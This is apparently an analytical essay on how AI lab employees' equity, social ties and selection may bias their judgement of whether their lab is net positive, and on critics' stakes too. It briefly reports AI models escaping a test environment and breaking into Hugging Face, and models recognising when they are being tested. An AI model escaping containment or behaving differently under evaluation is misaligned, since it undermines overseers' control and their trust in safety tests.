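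The most idealistic employees could be the most biased. Moore and colleagues suggested that people who are paid to take a side can explain their choice by the money, so they have less need to believe in that side. A recruit who came for the salary can admit that the company does harm without thinking less of himself, because he never claimed to be there to benefit others. Some critics worry that labs now attract people who only want to get rich. If Moore and colleagues are right, those employees may be able to judge the company most calmly, though they may also care less whether it does harm.

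A mission can also encourage honesty. Carlsmith describes Anthropic's stated mission as roughly to do what is best for the world regarding AI, and takes this to mean that every employee's job includes ensuring that their own interests don't increase the danger. An engineer at such a company can object to a rushed release by appealing to its stated mission. It is harder to use the mission to argue that the company shouldn't exist. Nell's colleagues might therefore criticise particular decisions more readily than they question whether the company should exist, and an outsider who heard only the criticism could overestimate how open-minded they were.

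Carlsmith also wrote that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the chance that it will help to cause a catastrophe. He hoped that if joining proved to be a mistake, he would admit it and leave. This was probably easier to write before he started than it would be after five years there. His view that one can do good work at a harmful company may help, because it would let him change his mind about Anthropic without condemning everything he had done there, but the same view could also become an excuse for staying.

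### Can anyone separate money from belonging?

Nell got her shares and most of her friends through the same job, so we can't tell from her opinions alone which has influenced her. Former employees who keep their shares but no longer see their colleagues every day offer only an imperfect test. If they became less convinced after leaving, belonging would look more important than money, but the comparison would exaggerate the effect of losing the colleagues because people who have begun to doubt a company are more likely to leave it.

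Researchers could make a better comparison by using joining dates. Two engineers who joined the same team six months apart, one before the company's value jumped and one after, could have the same colleagues but very different amounts of equity. If the engineers with more equity were no more convinced that the company was net positive, the size of the holding would probably matter little. Researchers could also compare engineers with similar holdings in two cities, one where nearly all their friends work in AI and one where hardly any do.

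Researchers could also test this with the share price, which can change sharply in a day while Nell's colleagues stay the same. If employees' belief in the company regularly rose and fell with the price, money would be a likely cause. Researchers would have to exclude days when news about the company's products or safety moved the price, since that news could also give employees good reason to change their minds.

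Even these comparisons could miss part of the effect of money, because money also affects who spends time with whom. Suppose Nell had meant to leave after a year, but stayed for two more because her shares had not vested. Over those two years, her colleagues gradually convinced her that the company was net positive. She might never have thought about the shares while weighing their arguments, so if somebody asked what had changed her mind, she would describe the conversations and not mention the shares. The conversations did change her mind, but she would have missed most of them if she had left when she planned to.

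## Do insiders know things about a lab that outsiders should defer to?

Nell may have become biased during her three years at the company, but she has also seen things her friend has not. She has used models months before their release, read reports on the safety tests they failed, and listened to managers argue about what to do next. A listener who discounts her opinion because of her stake should also give her credit for what she knows. How much credit depends on the question, because whether a company is net positive involves several questions, and an engineer has good evidence on only some of them.

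### What employees can see

| Part of the question | What Nell can see | Who may know as much or more |
|---|---|---|
| What the company's models can do | Unreleased models and internal test results | Outside testers, for some models |
| How carefully the company tests and releases them | Her own team's habits and some arguments about releases | Staff on the safety teams |
| Whether its leaders keep their word | Internal messages, and what happens to people who object | Senior staff and the board |
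| How it affects rival labs | News reports and gossip | The rivals' own staff |
| How it affects governments | Whatever the policy team passes on | Officials and legislators |
| What would have happened without it | Nothing | Nobody |

On the first three, the friend should normally trust Nell's account over a guess. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) argues more generally that lab employees see models the public hasn't seen, so it would be reckless not to take their warnings seriously.

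Even on these questions, an employee sees only part of the company, and the company as a whole can miss things. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. An OpenAI engineer who told a friend during those days that the tests were safely sealed off could have been wrong despite being sincere and well placed to know.

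Employees' views of rival labs may be less accurate than an outsider's, because employees hear so much about rivals from one another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. This is one person's impression, but he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, a careful lab's staff are badly placed to judge whether its rivals are worse, even though the belief that they are is the main justification for the lab's existence. The friend would do better to ask somebody at OpenAI whether it copied a safety practice because Anthropic had adopted it.

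Some effects on governments are public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find security flaws unnoticed for nearly two decades, and that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. An Anthropic engineer could confirm what Mythos did, but a White House official would know more about whether it changed policy. Neither could say whether another lab's model would have had the same effect six months later.

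A rough calculation shows when access outweighs bias. It again assumes a 30 per cent chance that Nell's stake makes her say yes whatever the truth is, and compares her with an unbiased outsider who judges each part correctly 60 per cent of the time. If Nell would be right 90 per cent of the time about whether the company tests its models carefully, were her stake to have no effect, her "yes" should raise the friend's confidence from 50 per cent to 72, while the outsider's should raise it only to 60. If her evidence about whether the company has made its rivals safer is no better than the outsider's, her "yes" should raise the friend's confidence only to 55 per cent, while the outsider's should again raise it to 60. Nell's unbiased judgement would have to be right about 69 per cent of the time for her "yes" to raise the friend's confidence as much as the outsider's.

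So the friend should defer to Nell about the tests but prefer an outsider's view of the rivals. Discounting everything she says by the same amount would lose good information about the tests and still trust her too much about the rivals.

### Why the parts they know do not settle the whole

The parts that Nell knows best may contribute least to the uncertainty. Suppose the company's effect on the risk of catastrophe is the sum of three things: what its own models do, how it changes its rivals, and how it changes governments. Suppose also that a well-read outsider's uncertainty about these has a standard deviation of half a percentage point for the first and a full point for each of the others. If the three are independent, the uncertainty about the total is

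√(0.5² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5 points

Someone who learned the first part exactly would still have an uncertainty of 1.4 points. Learning exactly how the company had changed its rivals would bring it down to 1.1. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks a lab's own models are the main danger would choose different ones. But much of the public dispute about Anthropic is over whether it makes other labs safer or faster, and reading every internal test report would not resolve that.

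Defenders of a safety-minded lab usually argue that it is more careful than its rivals, and that a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger by more than the extra competition adds to it. Employees can observe a good deal about how careful their own company is, though not necessarily about its rivals. Critics mostly dispute whether the company's presence reduces the danger overall.

This makes inside knowledge more useful for refuting the defence than for establishing it. If Nell discovered that managers were altering test results, the first step would fail, and the second probably would too. The friend should therefore give a lot of weight to a "no" based on something an employee saw, provided that other people can confirm it. If Nell finds that the tests are honest, the second step is as uncertain as before, so a "yes" based on three years of seeing careful work is good evidence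 only that the work is careful.

### What filters inside knowledge

Much of what employees know never reaches anybody outside. Nell's employment contract forbids her to disclose confidential information, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a computer could help someone repeat the attack. But confidentiality also withholds evidence that a listener could check. Nell can say whether she is worried, but she can't describe the test result that worries her, which her friend could have checked with a second employee. Axios called the Anthropic warnings self-evidently scary but also vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

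Review by a company's communications staff is a softer filter. Carlsmith showed Anthropic's communications staff his post about joining the company, and added that he was speaking only for himself. They may not have asked for any changes. But a writer who knows that the communications team will read a draft can leave out awkward material without being asked, and readers won't know that anything is missing.

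People also tone down what they say even when no one reviews it. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, public statements from the labs understate how dangerous their staff think AI is.

Former employees faced the harshest restrictions on what they could say. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing their vested equity. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman said he had not known about the threat to vested equity and was embarrassed by it, and the company said it had never carried out the threat. It then released most former employees from the promise.

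Under these agreements, Nell's former colleagues could have lost a great deal by speaking out. Yet a listener would turn to them for whatever Nell has left out, because they seem to have nothing left to lose. Since the agreements were secret, an outsider might also have taken their silence for contentment.

In June 2024 a group of current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary on the website AI for Less Suffering, the letter asked companies to commit to four things: no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture that lets staff criticise the company to regulators and the public, and no retaliation against people who go public after other routes have failed.

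The law has since addressed part of this problem. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. But the Act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, and it doesn't cover talking to journalists. A safety tester may therefore have a legal right to report something to the attorney general, while Nell could still lose her job for telling her friend the same thing.

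### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

Despite these filters, employees said a great deal in public in 2026. Their largest collective statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. A plain-text copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of these 1,134, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

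The statement's only request is for the US government to support international work on the technology and rules the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The reasons given are that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and that competition deters each company and country from slowing down alone. The statement contains no call for anyone to slow down now and no claim that any of the companies does more harm than good.

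Outsiders can learn from the statement that many people who work with unreleased models expect progress to speed up. Insiders have better evidence on this question than most people, and the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It is harder to tell how worried they are, because the wording had to suit people with very different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in a public comment that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

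Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". It opens by saying only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when by his account experts disagree over whether the chance of disaster is small or overwhelming. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, shared some of his regret but thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because blunter wording would have attracted fewer signatures. If so, the statement contains the minimum that more than a thousand employees would agree to, and many of them probably believe something stronger.

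OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Anthropic's chief executive and several of its other founders signed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language, according to Axios. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer. That makes their signatures less clearly against their own interest, even though they build AI for a living and hold shares in companies that profit from building it fast.

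The pattern of signatures fits this. thezvi quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's. The rate was highest at the company whose chief executive had signed. His approval may have made signing easier there, but a company that selects applicants who fear AI would also have more employees who wanted to sign.

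Some employees probably had more to lose by signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* points out that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs' talk of "doom" on the day his chief scientist signed. A signature from Meta is therefore somewhat better evidence of sincerity than one from Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. They could not have been hoping for public credit, and some may have feared consequences, but they also risked very little by signing anonymously.

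One comment did address the net-positive question directly. Swante Scholz, who works at Google, expressed worry that the company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe "much more likely". Scholz was criticizing a current employer under Scholz's own name, and the comment is far more damaging than the statement Scholz signed. But the worry is about how labs affect one another, and a Google engineer has little special evidence about that.

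### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up more than the signatories did. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. He had been at Anthropic for four months. Some headlines said three years, but that was his total time at the two companies, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press.

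Coxon told Mills that employees must stay six months before any shares vest, so he left two months too early to keep any. He pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks he was advertising the company, and giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

But he still held equity in OpenAI, which might make a reader suspicious of his attack on its main rival shortly before the rival went public. His statements don't fit that suspicion well. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he was harder on OpenAI, where he said staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", than on Anthropic, where he said they understood the risks. He also urged researchers at the labs to call for different conditions.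 If they succeeded in slowing the industry down, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value.

He did gain attention, which is a stake like any other. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that his post passed 100 million views within days, and Stanford HAI's *Upcoming Events* listed a public conversation between him and Rob Reich in November. But he could hardly have counted on so much attention, since a similar post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, had reached about 1 million views, and Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6.1 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that he was leaving the industry altogether, so he also gave up the salaries other labs would have paid him.

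Coxon's claim got 100 million views, but they don't make it any better supported. Lichtenberg sensibly warns against treating audience size as evidence. Opinions, true or not, can spread because people see others repeating them, and public anger about data centres had already made Americans more willing to hear bad news about AI.

So Coxon was very probably sincere, but it is less clear that he knew something outsiders didn't. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

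The admission deserves some weight because it weakened his own case, but not much, since a researcher who has spent four months training models will have missed most of what happens in a company of thousands. Still, his testimony about what he had seen of Anthropic's conduct was favourable. He condemned the company with an argument about competition, which the friend can assess without having worked there.

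He did report one observation from inside the work, that the models recognise when someone is testing them. He said this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even an honest safety test may reassure people too much. This should lower an outsider's confidence in what any lab's staff can know about their own models, including staff who think everything is fine.

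### Evan Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), responded to the resignation on X while still employed there. He wrote that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find one, but that he believed it was trying its best.

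These claims deserve different treatment, and the one about the missing plan is the most useful. Hubinger's job is to work on that problem, so he would almost certainly know if Anthropic had a plan. He also had reason to keep quiet, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and its staff stood to gain from a high share price. Two safety researchers at the company broadly supported his account. One, Samuel Marks, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Outsiders should accept that the company had no such plan in September 2026.

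A head of alignment may have a professional interest in saying that alignment is unsolved, since this makes his team's work seem more important. That could bias how he describes the difficulty, but it gives him much less reason to say that his team isn't on track, which most managers would rather not announce.

Hubinger knows a lot about AI models, but his 10 per cent figure also depends on how fast rivals move, what governments do and whether somebody solves the problem in time. It isn't far from what other experts had said without seeing Anthropic's latest models. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 per cent, or at 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it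 covers only ten years, a limit the survey didn't set. But there is no sign that it rests on secret information that would oblige everybody else to adopt it.

His position would lead him to believe that Anthropic is trying its best whether or not it is. The belief may well be true, but the friend should give it about as much weight as Nell's "yes".

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This may be because senior people see more and what they see worries them, in which case outsiders should probably be more worried too. But it could also be a selection effect, since senior employees tend to have joined earlier, when a lab was small and attracted people who already feared AI. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to follow the same people and see whether they grew more concerned as they were promoted.

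### Is the talk of danger marketing?

Many critics don't accept that any of these warnings run against the labs' interest. One argument is that telling people a product could end the world also shows investors how powerful it is. The other is that the labs want regulation that only large, established companies can afford to comply with.

If staff exaggerate the danger as marketing, they should sound more alarmed in public than in private, just as the stock analysts gave small investors rosier advice than they gave professionals. Coxon says that staff sound more alarmed in private. He is only one witness, but Axios reporters who had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months also found them increasingly "spooked and concerned".

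The charge also fits some statements better than others. "Our next model may be too powerful to control" could appeal to an investor who hears only the word "powerful", but "we do not yet have a plan" seems unlikely to attract anyone. The exchange also drew a reaction that an advertiser would not want. The writer Cal Newport responded with a post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*.

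The charge about regulation is stronger, and it applies more to Pacing the Frontier than to Coxon or Hubinger. Imagine two labs that each earn $10 billion a year while they race. If both slowed down, they would spend less on computing and earn $12 billion each. If only one slowed down, it would earn $5 billion and its rival $15 billion. Each lab earns more by racing whatever the other does, so neither will slow down by itself, but both would welcome a rule that slowed them down together. On these numbers, a lab that cared only about profit would endorse the July statement as readily as one that was terrified, so an outsider can learn very little from the endorsements about which kind of lab it is.

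The same numbers are an answer to Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, whom The Next Web quotes as saying of the signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." A lab can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still refuse to do it alone. But whether stopping alone would be futile depends on what rivals and China would do next, and the labs' staff have no special knowledge of either.

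The charge also doesn't show that the danger is small. A company can profit from a rule that is needed, as a seat belt maker would profit from a law requiring seat belts.

A lab that accepted real limits on its own training, even though they cost it money, would provide better evidence of its motives than signatures do. The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked for such a commitment in September 2026, calling on all the frontier labs to set up a pacing framework among themselves immediately instead of waiting for Washington (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had already written beside his signature in July that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Competition law may make an agreement difficult, as an OpenAI signatory noted.

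### Dangerous AI and a net-positive lab

None of the warnings is an admission that Anthropic does more harm than good, because the company's defenders also think AI is dangerous. According to Coxon, the staff believe they have the best chance of building very powerful AI safely because no rival would act as responsibly. This defence depends on AI being dangerous, since otherwise there would be little need for a lab whose main claim is that it is more careful than the others.

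This changes what counts as speaking against interest. A banker who calls mortgages dangerous is undermining her own business, but an Anthropic employee who calls AI dangerous is repeating the company's stated reason for existing, and may have said the same in her job interview. Her friend should be impressed by her frankness only if she says something that can't be reconciled with the company's defence, such as that its tests are worse than its rivals' or that those rivals would slow down if Anthropic did.

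Coxon and Hubinger both signed the July statement. In September they agreed that AI could kill everyone and that Anthropic had no plan to prevent it, and then one left and the other stayed. They had not seen all the same evidence, since Hubinger had been there much longer and worked directly on safety. But nothing either said in public suggests that they disagreed about what happens inside Anthropic. They disagreed about whether a company that understands the danger should keep building because its competitors will, and neither man's job gave him much evidence about that.

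## Does the same argument count against the critics?

People who think the labs do harm have stakes too. Tom, another invented example, is a researcher at a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, and he thinks Nell's company makes the world more dangerous. Donors fund his job because they worry about AI. Most of his friends share the worry, and he has spent six years telling people about it. If Nell's shares are a reason to discount her "yes", we also have reason to discount Tom's "no" because of his job. How much to discount it depends on what he would lose by changing his mind, which varies a lot among critics.

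### What critics have at stake

An author who has predicted catastrophe would probably sell fewer books and get fewer invitations if he said he had been wrong. A former employee who resigned in protest has a public stance that would be awkward to reverse. Jacob Coxon has this stake as well as his OpenAI equity. A rival company gains customers and recruits if people come to distrust Anthropic, so its engineers are no more disinterested when they criticize Anthropic than Nell is when she praises her employer.

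Tom's salary gives him less incentive to condemn Nell's company than it first appears to. His donors pay him because they think AI is dangerous, and Anthropic's defenders think so too. If he decided that AI is dangerous but that Anthropic makes it less so, his nonprofit could keep paying him to study the danger. His job would be at risk only if he decided that AI was safe. A campaigner whose group exists to shut the labs down has less freedom, because she could hardly keep her job after concluding that one of them does good.

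### The dispute over Mechanize's essay

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up whose stated long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. When someone reposted their essay on a forum in January 2026, most of the early argument was about who had been paid to believe what.

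Nick Laing, a commenter, called the essay's arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the Mechanize founders' business depends on speeding up AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that this logic "cuts both ways". By Bouchard's figures, MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. Bouchard thought the two arguably had a stronger financial motive than the founders, because the founders could easily find work in AI safety, while Yudkowsky and Soares had no skills they could use elsewhere.

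Several people disputed this. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, said the starting salary for one kind of OpenAI safety researcher was $310,000 to $460,000, with probably another $500,000 in equity, and pointed out that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another commenter noted that Soares had been a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could go back to industry. Barnett himself thought it very unlikely that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views, and guessed that Yudkowsky could earn as much doing something unrelated to AI risk.

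But a commenter, David T, pointed out in Bouchard's favor that MIRI's salaries are very high compared with most research or charity work, and that only people whom an AI company would hire are giving up a bigger salary by staying. An AI company would probably hire Soares, but it wouldn't hire everyone who works for a safety nonprofit.

Both sides also argued that their beliefs came before the money. Barnett said he had publicly doubted the arguments for AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. He was then working at Epoch AI, a research group that had taken money from donors worried about AI, so his doubts were not an obvious way to please its funders. Yudkowsky replied that he had twice changed MIRI's direction. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who was paying for rapid progress in AI, that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced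 that technical safety work would not be finished in time. He had also received a one-off gift of cryptocurrency, partly so that he could afford to change his mind again.

The 2001 episode is decent evidence that Yudkowsky will contradict a funder. However, both changes made him more worried about AI, and Bouchard asked whether he could afford to become less worried. Similarly, Barnett's record shows that his opinion didn't come from Mechanize, but his stake in the company could still make him slower to give it up.

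Bouchard's comparison seems wrong about the size of the stakes, since a possible billion dollars is far more than a $600,000 salary. Bouchard later said the comparison was meant to show how easily anyone can make such a charge, and did not accuse either side of being unduly influenced by money.

### A survey of people who agree, and a funder with friends at the lab

Selection affects critics' opinions as well as lab employees'. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control before 2100 was 25 per cent. One critic of the survey complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, given them memos by prominent people who held those ideas,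 and then presented the results as the views of leaders in the field.

An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely. Individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. But the organiser accepted that an event about existential risk attracts people who already worry about it, and people who think advanced AI is far off rarely become leaders in AI safety. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interview project, similarly warns that everyone interviewed was already at least partly convinced that AI is an existential risk. Many interviewees criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer them.

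Some of the stakes in AI safety push people towards the labs. Open Philanthropy, where Joe Carlsmith worked before he joined Anthropic, has been by far the largest funder of work on AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run it, is married to Anthropic's president. A critic charged that the public could not trust Open Philanthropy on AI safety because its main donor had invested in Anthropic and its staff had friends there. The critic's main evidence was that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund campaigns to stop the labs.

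These conflicts of interest are real, but the reluctance could have other explanations. The staff may have thought such campaigns wouldn't work. Another commenter blamed an excessive fear of bad publicity. Someone else reported that the staff generally thought a catastrophe from misaligned AI was more likely than Dario Amodei did, so friendship had not led them to share his view of the danger.

If the charge is right, Tom has a reason to go easy on Anthropic. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* called the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants the "800-pound gorilla" of the field, which a nonprofit would be unwise to annoy. Anthropic's staff may soon have as much influence. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the effective altruism movement, predicts that employees who donate their new wealth will agree enough to shape which safety work gets funded, because they share friends,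 information and a financial interest in the company. It also acknowledges that some may fund the company's critics and that government funding for safety research is growing.

### Bulverism

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis invented the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how they came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother answers, "Oh, you say that because you are a man," and Ezekiel concludes that he never needs to refute anyone again.

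Lewis gives the example of a man who calculates that he has a large bank balance. If you suspect wishful thinking, you have to check his figures, because studying how much he wants to be rich won't tell you whether he is right. His wishes matter only if you find a mistake, which they may help to explain.

Tom would be guilty of Bulverism if he said that Nell's company obviously does harm and that she can't see it because of her shares, and so would Nell if she said that Tom exaggerates because his donors like to be frightened. People can also use a label in place of a refutation. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, notes that the online debate has started to turn tribal, with people calling one another "doomer" or "accelerationist".

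Laing also answered part of the Mechanize essay, so his comment wasn't quite Bulverism. He rejected the essay's claim that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no meaningful evidence, and pointed to their examples of AI systems behaving in disturbing ways. But his remark about motives distracted people from the essay, as Lewis would have expected. A week after the repost, Bouchard could find only one comment on the essay's substance in a long argument about salaries.

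Lewis's rule is too strict when nobody can check the figures. If the man refused to show you his bank statement, his wish to be rich would be a fair reason to believe him less, though not a reason to think him poor. Nell's friend is often in this position, because the friend can't see the safety reports.

### The bias blind spot

People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they and the average American showed eight common biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.3 and the average American 6.8.

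Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 other students to compare themselves with their own classmates. These students still rated themselves as less biased, at 5.1 against 5.9 for their classmates. But they did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long tasks take. People can tell when they are putting off an essay, but they usually can't tell when they are judging an argument unfairly. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport found the same pattern.

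In another study, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told them that 70 to 80 per cent of people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Only 19 of the 79 admitted that they had been too generous. The other 60 thought their ratings were accurate or too modest, although only about 46 of the 91 could have been in the better half.

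The last study is closest to the quarrel between Nell and Tom. Researchers gave 20 pairs of students a fake test of social intelligence, then told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score thought the test was more valid than their partner did. The students in those pairs then read about this bias and judged how much it had affected each of them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its influence on their partner at 4.3 and on themselves at 3.6.

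Most of that difference came from the students with high scores, who saw the others' complaints as sour grapes. Students with low scores saw nearly as much bias in themselves as in their partners. If that holds outside the laboratory, a rich engineer may be especially quick to conclude that a critic is bitter. The study was small, though, and answers to a second question about the same bias showed no clear difference. The survey results are firmer, since Chandrashekar and colleagues later reproduced the blind spot in preregistered experiments.

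Pronin and colleagues advise people in a dispute to assume that the other side is as honest as they are, though no more so. For Tom, this means treating Nell's confidence that her shares haven't influenced her just as he treats his own confidence that his donors haven't influenced him.

### How rarely a charge of bias settles a disagreement

Suppose Tom accepts that Nell is as clever and well informed as he is. Her disagreement should make him less sure that her company does harm, unless he has a good reason to dismiss her view as biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, considers what would count as a good reason.

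Tom might reason that he is right, so Nell is wrong, and since she isn't stupid or ignorant, she must be biased. This is more or less Bulverism, and it would let him dismiss anyone who disagreed with him. His reasoning would be stronger if the evidence were so clear that no unbiased person could reject it. Members of the Flat Earth Society, for example, have seen photographs of the earth from space, so something must be wrong with how they weigh evidence. But Tom has no evidence that clear, because nobody can observe what the world would be like without Anthropic.

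Tom could also argue that one of them must be biased and that he knows he isn't. Ballantyne notes that the philosopher Richard Fumerton reasons this way about colleagues who disagree with him, though Fumerton admits it makes him sound "like a bit of a jerk". The blind spot undermines this argument, because Tom would feel unbiased whether or not he was.

His remaining option is to point to something that tends to bias people and show that it applies to Nell. Ballantyne takes an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You are sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel in a school music contest, and the man beside you is sure that Aksel did. You then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents seldom judge their children's playing fairly.

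Even this is harder than it looks. Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to be impartial, so Tom would also have to ask whether anything protects Nell's judgement, such as close friends among the critics. People rarely look for such protections in an opponent, and they tend to overestimate how self-interested others are. Tom also gains nothing from this method if it discredits him too.

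Ballantyne accepts that a charge of bias is justified in easy cases, such as Aksel's father or climate scientists paid by the oil industry. But he thinks that in most of the disagreements people care about, they can't justify such a charge and should hold their own views less firmly.

Nell's case falls between these. The experiments give Tom a fair reason to think that stakes like hers bias people, so he may discount her opinion somewhat. Suppose each of them would judge the question correctly 70 per cent of the time without the influence of a stake. If Tom treated them both as unaffected, their opinions would balance and he should be 50 per cent confident that the company does harm. If he allowed a 30 per cent chance that Nell's stake had determined her answer, he could be 60 per cent confident. If he then allowed the same chance for himself, his confidence should return to 50 per cent.

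### Do the stakes cancel out?

Opposite biases cancel only if they are about equally strong. Suppose Nell says her company lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, Tom says it raises the risk by one, and their friend splits the difference at zero. If their stakes have shifted each estimate by half a point, the midpoint would be zero without the stakes too. But if Nell's stake has shifted her estimate by 0.8 points and Tom's has shifted his by 0.2, then without those stakes Nell would have said the company lowers the risk by 0.2 points, and Tom would have said it raises the risk by 0.8. The midpoint would then be a rise of 0.3 points.

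So the friend has to compare the stakes. Suppose Nell has $10 million in shares, of which $3.7 million has not vested, roughly the same proportion as across Anthropic. Tom earns $200,000 a year and could earn about $900,000 in pay and equity at a lab if Kwa's figures are right.

| | Nell | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Leaving would cost her $3.7 million in unvested shares | Joining a lab would bring him about $700,000 more a year |
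| Friends and reputation | Favour thinking well of the company | Favour thinking badly of it |
| Exit options | Could live on her vested shares or work elsewhere | Could work at a lab, if one would hire him |
| View before the job | Undecided about the company | Already worried about AI, undecided about the company |

Nell's money and friends push her towards approving of the company. Tom's friends push him towards condemning it, but his best-paid alternative is to join it or one of its rivals, which would be more comfortable if he thought well of them. His stakes therefore partly offset each other, unlike hers. Neither had made up their mind about the company before taking their job, so their stakes could have influenced both verdicts. Tom was already worried about AI in general before he took his, which is a reason to trust that belief a little more than his verdict on the company.

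In Nell's favour, she can better afford to change her mind, because she would still have over $6 million if she resigned tomorrow. A campaigner with no technical training might have to take a large pay cut if she left her job, which could make her more biased than Tom even though she earns much less than Nell.

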